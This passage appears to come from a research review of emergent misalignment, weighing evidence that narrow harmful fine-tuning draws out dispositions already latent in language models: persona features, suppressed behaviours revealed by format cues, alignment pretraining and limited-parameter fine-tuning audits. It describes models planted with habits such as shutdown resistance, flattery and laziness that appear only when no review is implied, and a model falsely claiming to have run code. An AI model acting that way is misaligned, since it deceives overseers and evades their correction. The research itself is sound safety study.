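(rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before).

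If a model deceives in 10 percent of answers before fine-tuning and 55 percent afterwards, its susceptibility is the rise divided by the largest possible rise, 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. Average susceptibility ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so general damage may account for part of its score. Qwen's score may be near zero because the small add-on matrices trained during fine-tuning, known as LoRA adapters, did not reach some of its main components. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

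The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, but a susceptibility of 0.18 on discrimination. Whether a disposition counts as hidden can therefore depend on which questions researchers ask.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched GPT-4o's internal activity for the cause of emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many features, each responding to a particular kind of text. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared the features' activity before and after the model was fine-tuned on bad code or bad advice. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most and strengthened each one in the original model to see which produced misaligned answers.

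Ten features had especially strong effects. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

This feature became more active even when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment at that level. This resembles the threshold model of Waddington's flies, in which liability can rise without a visible change. A threshold could also explain why Schreiber and Goldstein's models had learned, on average, 93 percent of the coding task before they became measurably misaligned, so the late onset is only weak evidence that the tendency was new.

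*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigates where these features come from. The researchers found similar features in four open models. Changing the strength of individual features made up to 62 percent of an aligned model's answers misaligned. A search of a million web documents for text related to the features repeatedly turned up stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the features came from such text, but to establish it, researchers would have to remove the text and retrain the model.

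*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) showed that one model contained a related structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same passages twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. This difference followed a similar pattern in four unrelated subjects, including code and sport. When Nadaf blocked the pattern throughout fine-tuning on harmful data, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Blocking a random pattern had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

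However, blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. This left the model with no bad behaviour to generalize, so the result does not show that the pattern is needed specifically for the broad effect. Adding the pattern may also work much like an instruction to speak recklessly, which would show that the model can speak that way but not that it was inclined to.

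The same distinction applies to the toxic persona feature. A model needs some representation of villains to predict their lines in a novel, and it uses that representation whenever such text appears, so the representation is neither hidden nor, by itself, a disposition. It may act more like a potentiator, as pretraining seemed to in the noise experiments.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If refusal training normally hides a broad harmful disposition, this version should have shown it before any fine-tuning on bad advice. It scored 7 percent for misalignment, but only because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made it about as misaligned as the standard version. Refusal training therefore probably doesn't hide such a disposition, but another part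 of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant could.

Results from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and receives a score for each, are more mixed. Rewarding bad answers also caused broad misalignment in o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Here the version without safety training became more misaligned than the standard one, so safety training may offer some resistance. Wang and colleagues suggest that, because a score contains much less information than a written example, training may draw on a representation the model already has.

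Another possible sign of hidden structure is that a model's state before fine-tuning predicts its later behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) were able to use a model's internal activity on a set of questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. But that activity also reflects what each question is about. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, 2026) found that misalignment is more common on questions that leave more room for a harmful answer. This could produce the same correlation without a hidden disposition.

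### How much further training reverses the change

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the misalignment with little training. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, 0.1 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples, but 35 × 4 = 140.) After 35 steps on correct health advice, 0.5 percent were misaligned. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

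A quick recovery suggests that the model's earlier good behaviour survived underneath, like the counting skills under Jain and colleagues' wrappers. The recovery doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from, because further training can suppress a new behaviour as well as an old one.

Some quick recoveries may also be artefacts. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to restore its alignment, and a second round of risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They tested only one model.

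Even a real recovery can be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterward, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When instructed to format its answers as Python strings, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41 percent of the time.

Mixing harmless conversations into the insecure code from the start made the contrast much greater. When 90 percent of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned under ordinary conditions, but 25 percent were misaligned when it had to answer in the Python format. For GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, the figures were at most 2.1 percent and 43.3 percent. Training on ordinary conversations corrects behavior that appears in them but may miss behavior that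 appears only in unusual ones, much as selection removes genetic variants with visible effects and leaves those whose effects are hidden.

One of the original control datasets had a similar hidden effect. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code written for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the researchers added wording about preparing a class, 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. This is good evidence of a hidden disposition, but fine-tuning created it and a prompt revealed it. In GPT-4o, the rate was 0.3 percent.

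### Changing what a model reads in pretraining

Researchers can test the elicitation account more directly by changing the pretraining text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text from which they had filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories about malevolent machines and other non-human minds. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well.

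The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, only some of which the artificial documents covered.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, covered scenarios | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Added bad AI behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added good AI behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so the increase from 45 to 51 percent may reflect a weaker preference for good actions rather than a preference for bad ones. The reductions are better evidence that pretraining text shapes dispositions. Some of the effect survived later training as an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose bad actions 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model pretrained on ordinary text.

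The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Every model became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on any of these datasets, and no pretraining text gave consistent protection. Pretraining on text about badly behaved AI is therefore probably not necessary for emergent misalignment.

Fine-tuning could still have elicited a disposition learned from other text. The filter targeted text about AI and other non-human minds, but the features in GPT-4o and the open models also respond to villains in general. The experiment also compared the models only after fine-tuning. It did not compare how quickly each became misaligned, which was the informative difference in the gated network.

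Askin and colleagues recreated the elicitation account in a small model trained from scratch on artificial tasks. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the last or the first item in a sequence. They labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither was harmful. After pretraining the model, they taught it to give the aligned answer everywhere. They then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer to one task in one subject area, and measured how far this behaviour spread to other areas.

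On the easiest task, the spread was between 15 and 18 percent whether misaligned answers had made up 32.5 percent or all of the pretraining data. On the hardest task, it rose from about 7 to 15 percent. Earlier exposure can therefore help a suppressed behaviour return, at least on tasks the model has learned poorly. But all the models compared had seen misaligned answers in pretraining, so these results cannot show how far the behaviour would spread in a model that had never seen it.

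### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, extend the elicitation measures from capabilities to dispositions. They fine-tune a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. A model that already shows the behaviour in some situations should need only a small change to show it more widely. The test can distinguish such models only at an intermediate number of parameters, because no model learns anything with too few and every model learns the behaviour with too many.

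The researchers divide the score after this restricted training by the score after training all the parameters. If a model scores 30 for the behaviour after they train 5 percent of the parameters and 75 after they train all of them, the ratio is 0.4. They then compare this ratio with the ratios for models that lack the behaviour, or for other behaviours in the same model.

Researchers planted a different bad habit in each of five copies of Qwen3-8B: flattery of bad reasoning, failure to mention risks, laziness, resistance to shutdown and a preference for quick fixes. Each habit appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Five control models saw the same instructions but always behaved well. Ten standard techniques for exposing hidden behaviour failed to separate the two groups. When the researchers trained 5 percent of the parameters on 450 examples,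 every model with a planted habit scored higher for that habit than its control.

The method also worked with examples that only resembled the hidden behaviour. It distinguished seven models in AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours, from the Qwen model they were based on. However, the researchers had chosen those seven partly because their behaviour was especially clear.

Two further tests involved behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 sometimes expresses distress after several turns of conversation. Training 15 to 25 percent of an adapter's parameters was enough to bring out this behaviour fully in Gemma but not in two other models. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an earlier search had found prompts that make the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5 percent of the parameters trained, the ratio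 was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

The Qwen result is promising, but the behaviours may differ in how hard they are to teach. A false claim about running code is a small departure from ordinary helpful answers, while abuse and advice to take drugs are large ones that safety training probably opposes. A similar model that never makes such false claims would be a better control. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or gives a false positive. It also requires examples of the behaviour, so it can't find one that nobody has thought of.

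### Results of the four tests

The table applies the four tests to the main experiments.

| Experiment | There beforehand? | Hidden in ordinary use? | Mask identified? | Not supplied by the perturbation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (Betley and colleagues) | Not shown | Yes | No | No, the data show harmful conduct |
| Persona features (Wang and colleagues) | Features yes, disposition not shown | Features no | No | Not shown |
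| Blocked persona pattern (Nadaf) | Pattern yes, disposition not shown | Misaligned answers yes | No | Not shown |
| Teaching-purpose code, revealed by a prompt (Dubiński and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Cue known, mechanism not | Yes |
| Altered pretraining text (Tice, Radmard and colleagues) | Not shown | No, bad choices were already common | No | No, the data contain harmful advice |
| Artificial tasks (Askin and colleagues) | Yes | Probably | Later training, by design | Not shown |
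| Planted habits (Kane and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Cue known, mechanism not | Yes, by comparison with controls |
| False claims in Qwen (Kane and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, on the test prompts | No | Unclear |

The third test has the weakest support. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning weakens features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, so these features may act as a mask. If they do, weakening them should produce broad misalignment even without harmful examples or a stronger persona feature. The control would be to weaken random features by the same amount.

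To test whether the disposition came from pretraining, researchers could repeat the filtering experiment proposed for capabilities, but remove stories and conversations in which people deceive or harm others. They would then fine-tune a limited number of parameters in each model on insecure code. If the filtered model became misaligned much more slowly than the two comparison models, pretraining on the removed text must have made misalignment easier to induce. The text could have supplied a suppressed disposition, or only a persona that fine-tuning put to a new use. Weakening the suspected mask would help to distinguish between these explanations.
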